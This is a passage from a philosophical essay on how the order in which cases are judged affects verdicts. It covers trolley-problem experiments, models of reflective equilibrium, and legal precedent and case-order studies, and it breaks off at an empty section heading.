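| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |

Only the scores for Switch changed. They fell after Push and rose slightly after PosPush, though the rise was significant only on a one-sided test. Push and PosPush had no detectable effect on each other, even though people's scores for them differ by more than two points. This counts against the emotional explanation, because a lingering horror of pushing people should have lowered the scores for PosPush as well.

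Wiegmann and Waldmann tested whether the score for Push stays stable only because people are sure Push is wrong, which leaves the score little room to move. When they raised the number of people in danger from three to 1,000, the score for Push rose to near the middle of the scale and the score for Switch came closer to the top, but the asymmetry remained. It also appeared in stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas, even when the two cases came from different stories. In these stories, scores for cases built like Switch fell from 3.87 to 3.33 when they came second, while scores for those built like Push stayed at about 2.6. The theory fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 results less well, because there the scores for Push and Drop also moved a little towards approval.

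Wiegmann asks in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas and its implication* whether a psychological theory of this kind could help decide if these shifts show that our intuitions are flawed. It helps, but it can't decide the question by itself. The death on the side track is obviously relevant to whether the agent should throw the switch, so someone who had barely considered it before Push drew their attention to it has learned something. But Wiegmann and Waldmann describe people who attend to the killing at the expense of the rescue. A good judge should consider both, whichever case comes first, and neither group of readers does so fully.

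Whether the move is in the right direction depends on what makes Push wrong. According to the doctrine of double effect, Push is wrong because the man's death is the means of saving the others, a feature Switch lacks. Defenders of the doctrine should say that seeing Push first makes people's verdicts on Switch worse. Those who think a bystander may not kill one person to save five by either method, as Thomson came to think in 2008, should say it makes those verdicts better. We can't tell who is right from knowing how attention moves from one case to the other.

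Horne and Livengood also suggest that people may imagine a case more or less vividly depending on what they have just read, though they claim only that the evidence allows this. The change might count as an improvement if Push makes readers picture the person on the side track more clearly, but not if they picture the five no more clearly than before.

### Sacrificing teacups

Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, tried to separate the emotional explanation from the causal one by removing most of the emotion. They first repeated the standard experiment with 162 people and found the usual asymmetry. Then they replaced Push with a version of Drop, the trapdoor case. The gap between the two cases still depended on the order, but the effect was weaker, and neither case's score changed by a statistically significant amount. The researchers count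 this as evidence against the emotional explanation. It is weak evidence, since dropping a man to his death is still upsetting, and a weaker effect with less emotion is roughly what we would expect if the emotional explanation were correct.

Their next cases make a better test. In one, a toy train is about to break five teacups, and someone can divert it to a side track where it will break one. In the other, a toy truck is about to break the five cups, and the only way to stop it is to throw another teacup at it. These have the same causal structures as Switch and Push, but neither is likely to horrify anyone. When the researchers asked 333 people whether the action broke a household rule against breaking teacups, the order of the cases made no detectable difference to their answers.

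They then asked 311 people whether one teacup should be broken to save five, and this time the order affected judgments of both cases. People judged diverting the train 0.45 standard deviations less acceptable after the throwing case, and throwing a cup 0.27 standard deviations more acceptable after the diverting case.

The type of question can't fully explain the missing effect in the first teacup experiment. In a later experiment with human victims, people were somewhat more likely to say that throwing the switch broke a rule against killing if they had read Push first, although this result was borderline.

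The teacups are a problem for both theories. Strong emotion can't be necessary for an order effect if one appears when only teacups are at stake. The causal model theory, for its part, does not predict that judgments of the throwing case would shift, because the rescue depends on breaking the thrown cup, just as the rescue in Push depends on the man's death. Mihailov and colleagues still think their results support the causal model theory overall, perhaps with a limit on its scope. If objects have no rights, people may care only about how many break and ignore the causal paths. They call the two-way effect a puzzle and want to see it replicated.

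One explanation they consider is anchoring, in which the first answer serves as a starting point and the second stays too close to it. This is a distortion, because the score someone gave one case is not evidence about the next. A kinder reading is that people saw no important difference between throwing a cup and diverting a train towards one, and tried to treat like cases alike. That would justify bringing the two scores closer together, but it wouldn't justify both being higher when the diverting case came first.

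### A change that lasts

How long a change lasts is another clue to its cause. A mood should fade within hours, but people who have learned something should still know it later. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested this with the Transplant case, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use their organs to save five patients. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, but most people also agree with the principle that, when lives are at stake, you should do whatever it takes to save as many as possible.

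The researchers recruited 195 people online. Each read a series of short cases that ended either with Transplant or with a non-moral case, and then rated their agreement with the principle. They answered by moving a marker along an unnumbered line, so that their exact answer would be hard to remember and repeat. About six hours later, 67 of them came back and rated the principle again.

Among the participants who returned, those who had read Transplant agreed with the principle less than the others did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. The apparent decline in this difference was small enough to be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants did not return, but their first ratings did not differ significantly from those of the participants who did.

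This is the best evidence here that a single case can teach people something. Someone who thinks the surgeon may not take the organs can't consistently believe that you should save the most lives by whatever means necessary, so noticing the conflict gives them a good reason to give up one of the two beliefs. But a belief can last without being correct, and someone who accepts the principle could say that the participants should have changed their minds about Transplant instead. The study also compared people who had read Transplant with people who had not, so it shows how reading one case can affect a belief, but not what happens when the order of two cases is reversed.

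Horne and Livengood think that a pair of dilemmas is unlikely to have a lasting effect on professional philosophers, and that an effect that doesn't last is unlikely to matter to philosophy outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel agrees with the first point but not the second. The worry was that philosophers' opinions are unstable, so that something might push them in one direction today and in the other next month. It didn't depend on one questionnaire permanently changing a philosopher's mind.

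The claim that the effect fades is also hard to reconcile with the claim that philosophers were learning. If a philosopher learned from Push that throwing the switch is worse than it seemed, they should still think so a week later and give Switch the same low score when they read it on its own. If they have gone back to their old score, either they forgot what they learned or they never learned anything. An updating effect may well be a sign of learning in a lay person who is new to these cases, but distortion is the more likely explanation for a philosopher who has known both cases for years and whose verdict on Switch still depends on what came before it.

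## Reflective equilibrium and the cases one starts from

Philosophers who let one case change their verdict on another are often following the usual method of their field. They revise their moral principles and their judgments about cases in light of each other until the two fit, a state John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. If the result can depend on which case a person judged first, some order effects may come from sound moral reasoning rather than a lack of skill.

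### How the method works

Rawls set out the method of reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He had sketched a forerunner in 1951 that gave a central role to judgments shared by a group of "competent judges", but one person can carry out the 1971 version alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and anyone who defends a principle with arguments and examples is probably using it.

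Reflective equilibrium begins with considered judgments, which also featured in Rini's reply to the critics. Rawls required that people be confident in these judgments, know the facts, not be frightened or upset, and not stand to gain from the answer. A considered judgment can be about a particular case, such as Push, or a general question, such as whether like cases deserve like treatment.

The person then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Usually no plausible principle fits them all, so the person has to change the principle or give up a judgment. They keep revising one or the other until nothing conflicts. The result is still provisional, because a new case or argument can require further changes.

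The method has a narrow and a wide form. In the narrow form, people look for principles that match their initial judgments and correct those judgments only slightly. In the wide form, which Rawls favoured, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against each, and they may abandon any of their initial judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every possible principle and argument, so people can only get closer to this ideal.

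In a 1979 article, Norman Daniels described wide reflective equilibrium as a fit between three sets of beliefs: considered judgments, principles, and background theories, such as a theory of what a person is. He wanted the background theories to have some support of their own. For example, a theory of intention adds nothing to the case for the doctrine of double effect if our only reason to believe the theory is that it gives the verdicts we like on Switch and Push.

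### Three stable positions on the trolley cases

Suppose someone starts with three judgments: throwing the switch is permissible, pushing the man is wrong, and there is no morally relevant difference between the two. (In a 2017 talk, *Reflective Equilibrium Without Principles*, Thomas Schmidt argued that judgments of this last kind can take the place of principles.) If like cases deserve like treatment, the three judgments can't all be true, but giving up any one of them restores consistency.

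| Position | Judgment given up | Principle that fits the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Permit both | Pushing is wrong | Save as many lives as possible |
| Forbid both | Throwing the switch is permissible | Never kill one person to save others |
| Distinguish them | The cases are morally alike | The doctrine of the double effect |

Each position is stable, because the remaining judgments agree with each other and with the principle. But each also raises a problem. People who permit both have to explain why the surgeon in Transplant may not take one person's organs to save five. Those who forbid both must let five people die when turning a trolley would save them but kill one person. Those who distinguish the cases have to decide what the doctrine implies about Loop.

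A wider search may favour one of the three. Peter Singer argued in 2005 that we react more strongly to Push because our ancestors evolved in conditions where people could kill each other by hand, whereas killing someone by diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. Singer thinks this difference has no moral significance. Anyone who agrees has a reason to distrust their verdict on Push and to permit both.

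Without such an argument, the first firm verdict may decide the matter. A person might take the cases one at a time and apply each firm verdict to any later case that seems alike. If they start with Switch, they approve of throwing the switch and conclude that pushing is permissible too. If they start with Push, they condemn pushing and conclude that throwing the switch is also wrong. Either way, they never hold two conflicting verdicts that would make them ask whether the cases are alike, so they never arrive at the doctrine of double effect.

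Real people respond less symmetrically, since in most of the experiments reading Switch first did little to make pushing seem acceptable. More realistically, people who have approved of throwing the switch still recoil from Push, so they look for a difference between the cases and end up accepting the doctrine of double effect. People who have just condemned Push see Switch as another killing and conclude that both acts are wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 results on the doctrine fit this account, but their 2015 results do not.

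### A formal model

Most descriptions of reflective equilibrium don't specify how to trade a simple principle against a judgment that it contradicts. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model that does, and that a computer can run. A position in the model consists of a person's commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Its score is

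Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account is how well the theory's implications match the commitments, and systematicity is how much the theory implies with how few principles. Faithfulness is how far the current commitments preserve the initial ones. Each of the three equals 1 − x², with x calculated as follows:

- For account, add one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication on which the person has no view. Divide the total by the number of sentences under discussion, counting a sentence and its negation as one.
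- For systematicity, take the number of principles minus one, and divide by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves.
- For faithfulness, add one point for each initial commitment that the person has denied or dropped, and divide by the number of sentences under discussion. New commitments cost nothing.

The simulated person chooses the theory that scores best with their initial commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and so on until neither changes. If two options tie and the person doesn't already hold one of them, the computer picks one at random. Beisbart and colleagues call the result a full equilibrium if no other position scores higher and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

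The six sentences in the trolley example are the three starting judgments and the three principles in the table. I assume that the first two principles imply that the cases are alike and that the doctrine implies they are not. Someone who adopts any one of the principles and accepts everything it implies scores 1 for both account and systematicity, but they must deny one starting judgment, so their faithfulness is 1 − (1/6)², or about 0.972.

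In their own examples, Beisbart and colleagues used weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With these weights, all three trolley positions score 0.997. Someone who keeps all three starting judgments scores at most 0.990, because no consistent theory fits them. Resolving the conflict therefore scores higher than keeping it, but the three ways of resolving it are tied, so the computer would have to choose among them at random.

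The tie breaks if the person also believes that the surgeon may not take the organs. Permitting both trolley actions would then require them to deny two starting judgments, while each of the other positions would still require denying only one. If they also share Thomson's view that the agent in Loop may turn the trolley, and the doctrine forbids this, then every position requires two denials and the tie returns. So the cases a person starts from can determine which principle fits their judgments best, even if they reason perfectly.

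How firmly a person holds each commitment could also break the tie. Beisbart and colleagues left differences in firmness out of their model, but they note that it could include them. A person who is surer about Push than about Switch would then have a reason to keep the verdict on Push, whichever case they read first.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same end

Beisbart and colleagues first ran the model on an abstract topic with seven sentences and four sets of initial commitments. Three of the sets led to the same full equilibrium, although one of the three was inconsistent at the start. The fourth supported two principles equally well, and the model picked one at random. Of 500 further runs on the same topic from random starting points, 95% ended at a position with the highest possible score.

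Later simulations with the same model covered 13,000 randomly generated topics, with two random starting points for each. Of the starting points that led to a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. When each of a topic's two starting points led to exactly one equilibrium, they led to the same one 27% of the time.

Even when people ended up in different places, they tended to disagree less than before. Among pairs where both starting points led to a full equilibrium, the two sets of commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction, in 7% of cases at the start and 31% at the end. Another set of simulations covered 30 topics and, for each, used every starting point that contained no flat contradiction. On a typical topic, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ones. However, for every sentence on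 every topic, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its negation.

These simulations are evidence against the charge that reflective equilibrium can lead a person to any view, at least when that person starts with a given set of commitments. They are not evidence about how much moral disagreement would survive reflection, because the topics were small and random, and the simulated people never learned of each other's views. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) studied whole communities with a different model, which guaranteed that each member would reach an equilibrium. They found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria.

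### Starting judgments and the order of reflection

Two people who start with different convictions about killing may end up with different principles, however carefully they reason, because their conclusions depend on their starting judgments. Dependence on order is stranger. It means that the same person, starting with the same convictions and considering the same cases and arguments, would reach different conclusions if they considered them in a different order.

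In the formal model, the outcome can hardly depend on order. The simulated person starts with all their initial commitments, compares every possible theory at each step, and gives no commitment extra weight for having come first. One starting point can lead to different end points only through random choices between tied options. In the larger simulations, this happened for 23% of the starting points that reached a full equilibrium.

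Nobody can compare every theory at once, though. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers usually describe the method as piecemeal, and they suggest a variant in which a person changes at most one commitment at a time. The order of the changes could then matter.

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, expects the order in which someone hears arguments to matter a great deal. Someone could hear all the reasonable arguments in ethics in vastly many sequences, and McPherson thinks it very plausible that these would not all lead to one theory, or even to a group of similar theories. If so, there might be no fact about what a person would believe after considering everything, only facts about what they would believe after considering it in a particular order.

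McPherson cites Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment as evidence. The experiment is suggestive, but its participants scored each case once and did not revisit it, and revisiting cases is the main thing people do in reflective equilibrium. Its finding about the doctrine of the double effect also failed to replicate. So there is good evidence that order changes people's first verdicts, but little evidence that it changes the views they would reach after long reflection.

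First verdicts can still affect the outcome, because reflection starts from them. Suppose someone condemns Push and then disapproves of Switch because they have just read Push. They now believe that both acts are wrong and that the cases are alike. Forbidding both fits these judgments perfectly and scores 1 in the model, so no conflict prompts them to reconsider Switch. If they had read Switch first and approved of it, they would have had a conflict to resolve. Their judgments seem to support each other, but they agree only because one influenced the other. The order effect has become a difference in starting judgments, and the person may never notice.

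### Excluding and reopening verdicts

Rawls's conditions on considered judgments would remove some of these first verdicts. If horror at Push carries over to Switch, the reader is judging Switch while upset, which Rawls does not allow. But on Wiegmann and Waldmann's explanation, Push changes what readers pay attention to. Such readers can be calm, well informed and impartial, so Rawls's conditions don't obviously exclude their verdicts. Requiring confidence may not help much either, since the philosophers who claimed stable opinions in 2015 did not show smaller order effects.

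In *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) argue against filtering judgments before seeking reflective equilibrium. They would assess possible distortions during the process. This makes sense for order effects, because people often discover them only by learning some psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that psychological theories could alert people to order effects so that they can compensate.

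It is harder to say how they should compensate, because a philosopher can know that Switch seems worse after Push without knowing which verdict to discount. McPherson complains more broadly that in wide reflective equilibrium every dispute about method becomes one more thing to consider, so the method resolves none of them. The complaint seems fair here, since people who use the method still need an argument about whether seeing Push first informs or distorts their view of Switch.

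Rawls also allowed people to revise any verdict, and treated even the firmest convictions as only "provisional fixed points". An earlier verdict does not bind a later one as a precedent can bind a court, so having approved of Switch first is not a reason to approve of pushing. Thomson reconsidered Switch more than twenty years after publishing a verdict on it. Rechnitzer (2022), in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, reconstructs Thomson's later argument as an application of the method. The reconstruction supports changing one of Thomson's commitments, but the resulting position still falls short of a justified equilibrium.

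Reconsidering a verdict doesn't always undo the effect of order. Someone who thinks both actions are wrong can return to Switch and find no problem, because throwing the switch now violates their principle. They are more likely to notice a problem if they compare their position with the other two and ask what supports their verdict on Switch apart from its fit with the principle. Rawls's account doesn't make order a reason for a verdict, but people who follow the method sincerely may still keep a verdict they hold only because of order.

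Some orders might be better than others. *Directed reflective equilibrium* (2020) proposes a version of the method with guidance on how to order different types of cases. Teachers use the same idea when they introduce a simple case before a complicated one. If there is a best order for Switch and Push, people who judge them in that order should trust their verdicts more. But this would justify at most one of the two orders in an experiment, and philosophers who saw the other would still have reason to reconsider their verdicts.

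### Is path dependence a defect?

Path dependence means that the result depends on the route taken to it. Rawls acknowledged that one person might have several possible equilibria, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which one they reach. He set the matter aside, partly because he was describing people's moral views and not trying to establish which are true.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify moral beliefs. They were willing to assume that any one person would always reach the same equilibrium, but objected that people with different starting points would reach different ones. They also pointed out that someone could calmly and confidently judge that killing at random is morally required, which would count as a considered judgment and might survive in equilibrium. McPherson's objection goes further, because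 it applies to a single person with sensible starting points. Other critics make the related complaint that if a person's judgments and principles can fit together in several ways, the choice between them is arbitrary.

Defenders answer that an equilibrium doesn't have to be unique to be worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a belief can become better justified when it fits with the rest of what a person thinks after reflection, even if the method does not guarantee that the belief is true. T. M. Scanlon holds that reaching an equilibrium doesn't automatically justify a view. On his view, when two people reach different equilibria, we should find where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. Perhaps one started from a judgment we reject, or overlooked a principle. If we are content with both decisions, we can accept that both views are justified.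 Scanlon calls this pluralism, and does not think it makes justification relative to the person.

Scanlon's test is a good answer to Kelly and McGrath, since it lets us criticise the person who believes in random killing. But it raises a problem for someone whose view depends on the order in which they read the cases. Suppose two philosophers began with the same convictions, and one now accepts the doctrine of double effect while the other forbids both actions. They diverged because one read Switch first and the other read Push first. Neither can offer this as a reason for their view. If the second philosopher can say what Push revealed about Switch, the first can consider that point too, and the order no longer matters. If not, the second philosopher's verdict on Switch loses much of its support.

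In some cases the reasons may be balanced, as in the model's three-way tie. A philosopher could then reasonably hold any of the three trolley positions, even if order determined which one. This path dependence would limit how far anyone else should trust the result, even though it would not be a mistake in the philosopher's reasoning. If exactly one of the positions is true, and different routes lead equal numbers of philosophers to each, then two-thirds of them hold a false position. All of them may be justified, but nobody has a reason to defer to any one of them about which position is true.

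## Precedent and reasoning from earlier cases

Someone who has just approved of throwing the switch is free to change their mind when they come to Push. By contrast, a judge in a common law system, such as England's or the United States', often has to follow an earlier court's ruling on a point of law, even if the judge thinks it was wrong. The order in which cases reach the courts can therefore change who wins, without any judge reasoning badly.

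### Evidence and authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes the theoretical authority of an earlier decision from its practical authority. A decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it, such as full evidence and plenty of time, are good reasons to believe it is correct. It is then evidence about the law, much as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence about an illness. Some legal systems officially use past cases only in this way. French judgments on civil wrongs, for example, must cite one of five short articles of the civil code and do not mention earlier cases, although lawyers regularly bring those cases to the court's attention.

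In common law systems, past decisions also have practical authority, meaning they partly make the law. If a judge learns that an earlier court heard its case in a hurry and overlooked a good argument, the decision becomes poor evidence of the right answer, but it binds the judge as much as before. Lawyers call the practice of following past decisions *stare decisis*, or standing by things decided.

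*Precedent as Permission* argues that precedent is useful even if judges remain free to depart from it, because it gives them an efficient route to "pretty good legal answers" and helps them resist political pressure.

Premise 2 of the critics' argument was that case order has no bearing on what is right. If an earlier decision is only evidence of the correct answer, the premise holds, because case order can change what a judge knows but not which answer is correct. If the decision has practical authority, the premise is false in law, since the correct legal outcome of the later case depends on what the earlier court decided. The question for ethics is whether moral verdicts ever have such authority.

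### Why follow a mistaken decision?

A common defence of precedent is equality. If two people's situations are legally the same, a court that favours one and not the other treats them unequally. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, equality is a poor reason to repeat a mistake. If the first person won a case they should have lost, they were lucky, and that doesn't entitle the next person to win too.

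Equality is a better reason to follow precedent when the law allowed either answer and the earlier court therefore made no mistake. For example, when someone innocently buys stolen goods, the buyer and the original owner are both blameless, and legal systems disagree about who should keep the goods. Once a court has chosen, later courts have a reason to make the same choice, so that the next buyer fares the same as the last.

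People's expectations may also give courts a reason to follow past decisions, but this defence is close to circular. People are entitled to expect courts to follow a past decision only if courts have a practice of doing so, or some other good reason to. The past decision alone does not create that entitlement, just as a company that orders stationery in January does not owe its supplier another order in June.

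The strongest reason for following mistaken decisions is predictability. Judges make errors and disagree, so people could not easily plan around the law if judges decided every case afresh. They can plan around a slightly mistaken rule if they know that courts will apply it. Courts have to weigh this predictability against how bad the rule is, so it supports following some mistaken decisions but not all.

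### Horty's account of constraint

It is hard to say exactly what a past decision requires of a later court. In *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011), the philosopher John Horty treats this as a problem in logic. He developed two models of how precedent constrains courts, the result model and the reason model. Both describe a case by its factors, which are facts that count in favour of one side.

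In the result model, an earlier decision binds a later court if the winning side's position is at least as strong in the later case. Let P be the set of factors for the claimant in the earlier case and D the set for the defendant, and let P′ and D′ be the corresponding sets in the later case. If the defendant won the earlier case, the defendant must win the later one whenever

P′ ⊆ P and D ⊆ D′,

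that is, whenever the claimant has no new factors and the defendant has kept all the old ones. If the claimant won, the claimant must win again whenever P ⊆ P′ and D′ ⊆ D.

An example from the law of trusts shows how this can make order matter. A trustee looks after property for someone else, the claimant, but wrongly gives it away. The claimant sues the recipient, the defendant, to get it back. In case A, the defendant paid nothing, which favours the claimant (factor p), but did not know that the trustee was acting wrongly, which favours the defendant (d1). Case B has the same two factors and one more for the defendant, who has since used the property as security for a loan (d2).

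Suppose the claimant's position is stronger in A than in B, but the court is inclined to find for the defendant in A and for the claimant in B. If the court decides A first, the defendant wins, and the court must then find for the defendant in B too, because the defendant's position is even stronger there. If it decides B first, the claimant wins, and the court must then find for the claimant in A, where the claimant's position is stronger.

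These are strange inclinations for a single judge, because d2 is supposed to help the defendant, but they are less strange in a court with several judges. The judge who hears A may think that good faith is always enough, while the judge who hears B thinks that people should always return what they didn't pay for. Each judge's view is consistent, but the two views conflict, and which one becomes law depends on which case comes first.

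This court follows its own rules perfectly, yet it violates order invariance in both cases. The effect is also a genuine ordering effect in Horne and Livengood's sense, because the law after both decisions depends on which case came first, whereas an ideal Bayesian learner reaches the same final beliefs in either order.

If the court had the opposite inclinations, for the claimant in A and the defendant in B, neither decision would bind it in the other case, and it would reach the same verdicts in either order. So in Horty's result model, order changes the verdicts only when the court's inclinations are inconsistent with each other.

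### What condemning Push commits someone to

The usual verdicts on the trolley cases are consistent. In Horty's terms, Switch has one factor in favour of acting, that it saves five people, and one against, that it kills someone. Push has both of these and another factor against acting, that it uses a person as a means. Someone who condemned throwing the switch would therefore have to condemn pushing, but someone who condemns pushing can still approve of throwing the switch, because the case against it is weaker. In experiments, people tend to think worse of Switch after condemning Push, but under the result model the earlier verdict gives them no reason to.

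The reason model can give them one, because under this model the earlier court's reason for its decision also matters. A court ranks that reason above the reasons on the losing side, and later courts may add to this ranking but not contradict it. Someone who condemns Push because it kills an innocent person has ranked not killing above saving five. Switch involves the same two considerations and nothing new in favour of acting, so they must condemn it too. If they instead condemn Push because it kills someone as a means, they have ranked only avoiding that kind of killing above saving five, and can decide Switch either way.

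This resembles one of Wiegmann and colleagues' explanations for the order effect, which is that people who condemn Push adopt a crude principle against killing and then apply it to Switch. If this explanation is right, these people are treating their own verdict as a broad precedent. A court would have some justification for doing this if, as Horty argues in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, courts gradually build a ranking of reasons for society to share. A person filling in a questionnaire has no such task, and can conclude that the principle was too broad.

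### Distinguishing and overruling

Courts have two ways to avoid following an earlier decision. They can distinguish it, by finding a relevant difference between the cases, or overrule it, by declaring that it was wrong.

Suppose an earlier court ordered a recipient who had paid nothing for some property to return it. A later recipient has also paid nothing but has used the property as security for a loan. The later court may decide that the loan matters and let the recipient keep the property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new ruling must keep all the factors in the old one, add to them, and still support the result of the earlier case. A court can distinguish an earlier decision in this way even if it has no power to overrule it.

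These conditions may leave courts more room to distinguish earlier cases than Horty's reason model does. A court that had condemned Push as a killing could perhaps narrow its ruling to killing someone as a means, since the narrower ruling still condemns Push. But in the trust example, a court that has already found for the defendant in A can't distinguish B to find for the claimant, because the only new fact in B is the loan, which is a further reason to find for the defendant. The court would need a new fact in the claimant's favour, such as a warning that the recipient had ignored.

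Overruling is more drastic, and courts usually require more than a belief that the earlier decision was wrong. The trust example shows why they might. Suppose the court overrules any precedent that conflicts with its inclination. It will then find for the defendant in A and for the claimant in B in either order. This is unfair, because the defendant with the stronger position loses and the one with the weaker position wins. Although the verdicts no longer depend on order, the resulting law still does, because the last case determines it instead of the first.

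A judge with these inclinations can therefore satisfy order invariance or treat the two defendants consistently, but not both. To do both, the judge must change one of the inclinations, which means working out whether the person who paid nothing should have to return the property. Reflective equilibrium requires this kind of mutual adjustment, and following precedent lets a court postpone it.

Two courts can also create conflicting precedents if they decide A and B without knowing of each other's decisions. A later court with a similar case would then have to find for both sides. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) proposes resolving such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts.

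### The value and cost of path dependence

The trust example is a small case of path dependence. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), argues that *stare decisis* makes the whole common law path dependent, and describes three ways in which this happens:

- Increasing returns: each decision makes it more likely that the next will take a particular form.
- Evolution: the law changes in bursts, but its history limits what it can change into.
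- Sequencing: several decision-makers choose between competing options one after another, so the order in which the options come up can affect which one wins.

The trust example involves both increasing returns, because the first decision determines the next one, and sequencing, because the order of the cases determines the first decision.

Following precedent makes the law path dependent, but it also makes courts predictable. *The Path Dependence of the Law* adds that precedent restrains judges and juries who might otherwise follow idiosyncratic preferences. Precedent is a disadvantage when circumstances change or the first court was wrong, because judges are then less able to adapt the law. They may also be slower to notice that it needs adapting, because they don't have to justify a decision afresh if they see nothing new in the case. For example, the common law rule that a husband could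 not be guilty of raping his wife survived into the twentieth century, when more and more people recognised it as objectionable.

Hathaway concludes that, other things being equal, courts should consider relaxing *stare decisis* where they expect path dependence to be especially harmful. This is sensible, but it requires courts to estimate the harm a rule does while they are still following it. It also gives some support to the critics of moral expertise, because there would be no reason to relax a rule that produces path dependence if path dependence were harmless. A court accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for predictability, but a person has no good reason to accept such a loss without getting something in return.

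### Order effects in legal decisions

Courts may also show order effects unrelated to the duty to follow precedent. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) looked for such effects in five studies with 1,023 participants. Three tested whether judging one case affects the verdict on another, and two tested a possible explanation.

The 199 participants in Study 1 imagined they were judges. In each of two cases, a hospital patient wanted to end his life on the premises so that two other patients could receive his organs, and the court had to decide whether this would be lawful. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other.

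Studies 2 and 3 used a criminal case based on the trial of two shipwrecked English sailors in 1884. Three men are starving in a lifeboat, and two survive by killing and eating the third. In the apprentice case, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and do so after he falls asleep. In the captain case, all three draw lots, and the captain loses and lets the others kill him. Participants acted as jurors and decided whether the survivors were guilty or had been forced by their circumstances. In Study 3, some people judged the apprentice case alone and others judged it after the captain case.

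| Study | Verdict | Case judged first or alone | Case judged second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application granted, multiple sclerosis | 62% | 39% |
| 1 | Application granted, depression | 21% | 9% |
| 2 | Guilty, captain case | 37% | 48% |
| 2 | Guilty, apprentice case | 71% | 82% |
| 3 | Guilty, apprentice case | 71% | 92% |

Troop and Lagnado found that judgments of one case in each pair changed with the order, while judgments of the other were fairly stable. In Study 1, most people granted the application in the multiple sclerosis case when they saw it first, but most refused it after judging the depression case. As with Switch after Push, the second verdict moved towards the first. Ratings of the depression case were stable on a 100-point acceptability scale, though significantly fewer people granted that application when it came second.

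In Study 2, the order of the cases mainly affected judgments of the apprentice case, and in the opposite direction. People judged the killing of the apprentice more harshly after the captain case, which most of them had excused. The rise in guilty verdicts was only borderline significant, but ratings of how reasonable the defence was fell clearly, from 52 to 36 out of 100. The change in the captain case was small enough to be due to chance. Study 3 also found harsher judgments of the apprentice case, with a larger rise in guilty verdicts.

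### Why precedent doesn't explain the harsher verdicts

Following precedent can make a second verdict more like the first or have no effect on it, but it can't make the second verdict less like the first. A juror who excuses the captain's killers because starving men may kill to survive has a reason to excuse the apprentice's killers too. A juror who excuses the captain's killers because they drew lots can distinguish the apprentice case, where nobody did. That juror should then judge the apprentice case as they would have judged it alone, so the share of guilty verdicts should stay the same.

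Precedent could produce more guilty verdicts in one way. A juror who convicts the captain's killers, despite the fair draw, has to convict the apprentice's killers as well. This explanation is unlikely given the numbers in Study 3. Of the 98 people who judged the apprentice case second, about 29 would have acquitted if they had decided like those who saw it alone. Only 8 did, so at least 21 or so convicted because they had judged the captain case first. For precedent to explain this, half of the 42 people who convicted in the captain case would have to be people who would otherwise convict men for killing the loser of a fair draw but acquit men for killing a sleeping apprentice.

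Perhaps people learned from the captain case that the sailors could have chosen their victim fairly. Troop and Lagnado tried to produce the same effect in other ways. In Study 3, a third group read the apprentice case with a statement from the prosecutor that the men could have drawn lots, and 75% convicted, not significantly more than the 71% who convicted without the statement. In Study 4, students who discussed the case in groups convicted as often as those who judged it alone (72% in both). In Study 5, the prosecutor told some participants about a real shipwreck whose survivors had drawn lots. Of the participants given this example, 37% later mentioned a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% of the others, but the group as a whole was hardly more likely to convict (68% against 63%).

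This counts against the learning explanation, but not decisively. Most people in Study 5 still didn't mention a fairer method, and judging a case in which men draw lots may impress the point on people more than hearing a prosecutor mention it.

The apprentice's killers may instead have looked worse by comparison. *It's all relative* reports such contrast effects in decisions like those of grand juries and parole boards. After reading cases with weak evidence, people were more likely to send a later case to trial, and after reading weak parole applications, they thought later applicants were more rehabilitated. That would be a bias, since the weakness of someone else's case is no reason to put a person on trial. But contrast can't fully explain the results of the legal studies either, because the multiple sclerosis application looked worse after the depression case, when contrast should have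 made it look better.

Few of the participants had any legal training. This matters less for the lifeboat cases, because lay jurors decide real murder trials, though their verdicts don't set precedents. The question in Study 1 would go to an experienced judge, whose ruling could become a precedent, but the study didn't test judges. No participants were told that an earlier verdict bound them, and 88% of those in Study 2 said that each legal case should be decided on its own merits. The results show that order can affect legal verdicts even when precedent gives no reason for an effect.

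If judges are subject to the same order effects, precedent will make those effects worse. A judge who refuses an application only because of the case heard just before it may set a rule that later courts must follow. Troop and Lagnado suggest that courts might follow precedent less rigidly where there are few earlier decisions, but think that researchers should first find out what causes the effects.

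### An adviser's own past verdicts

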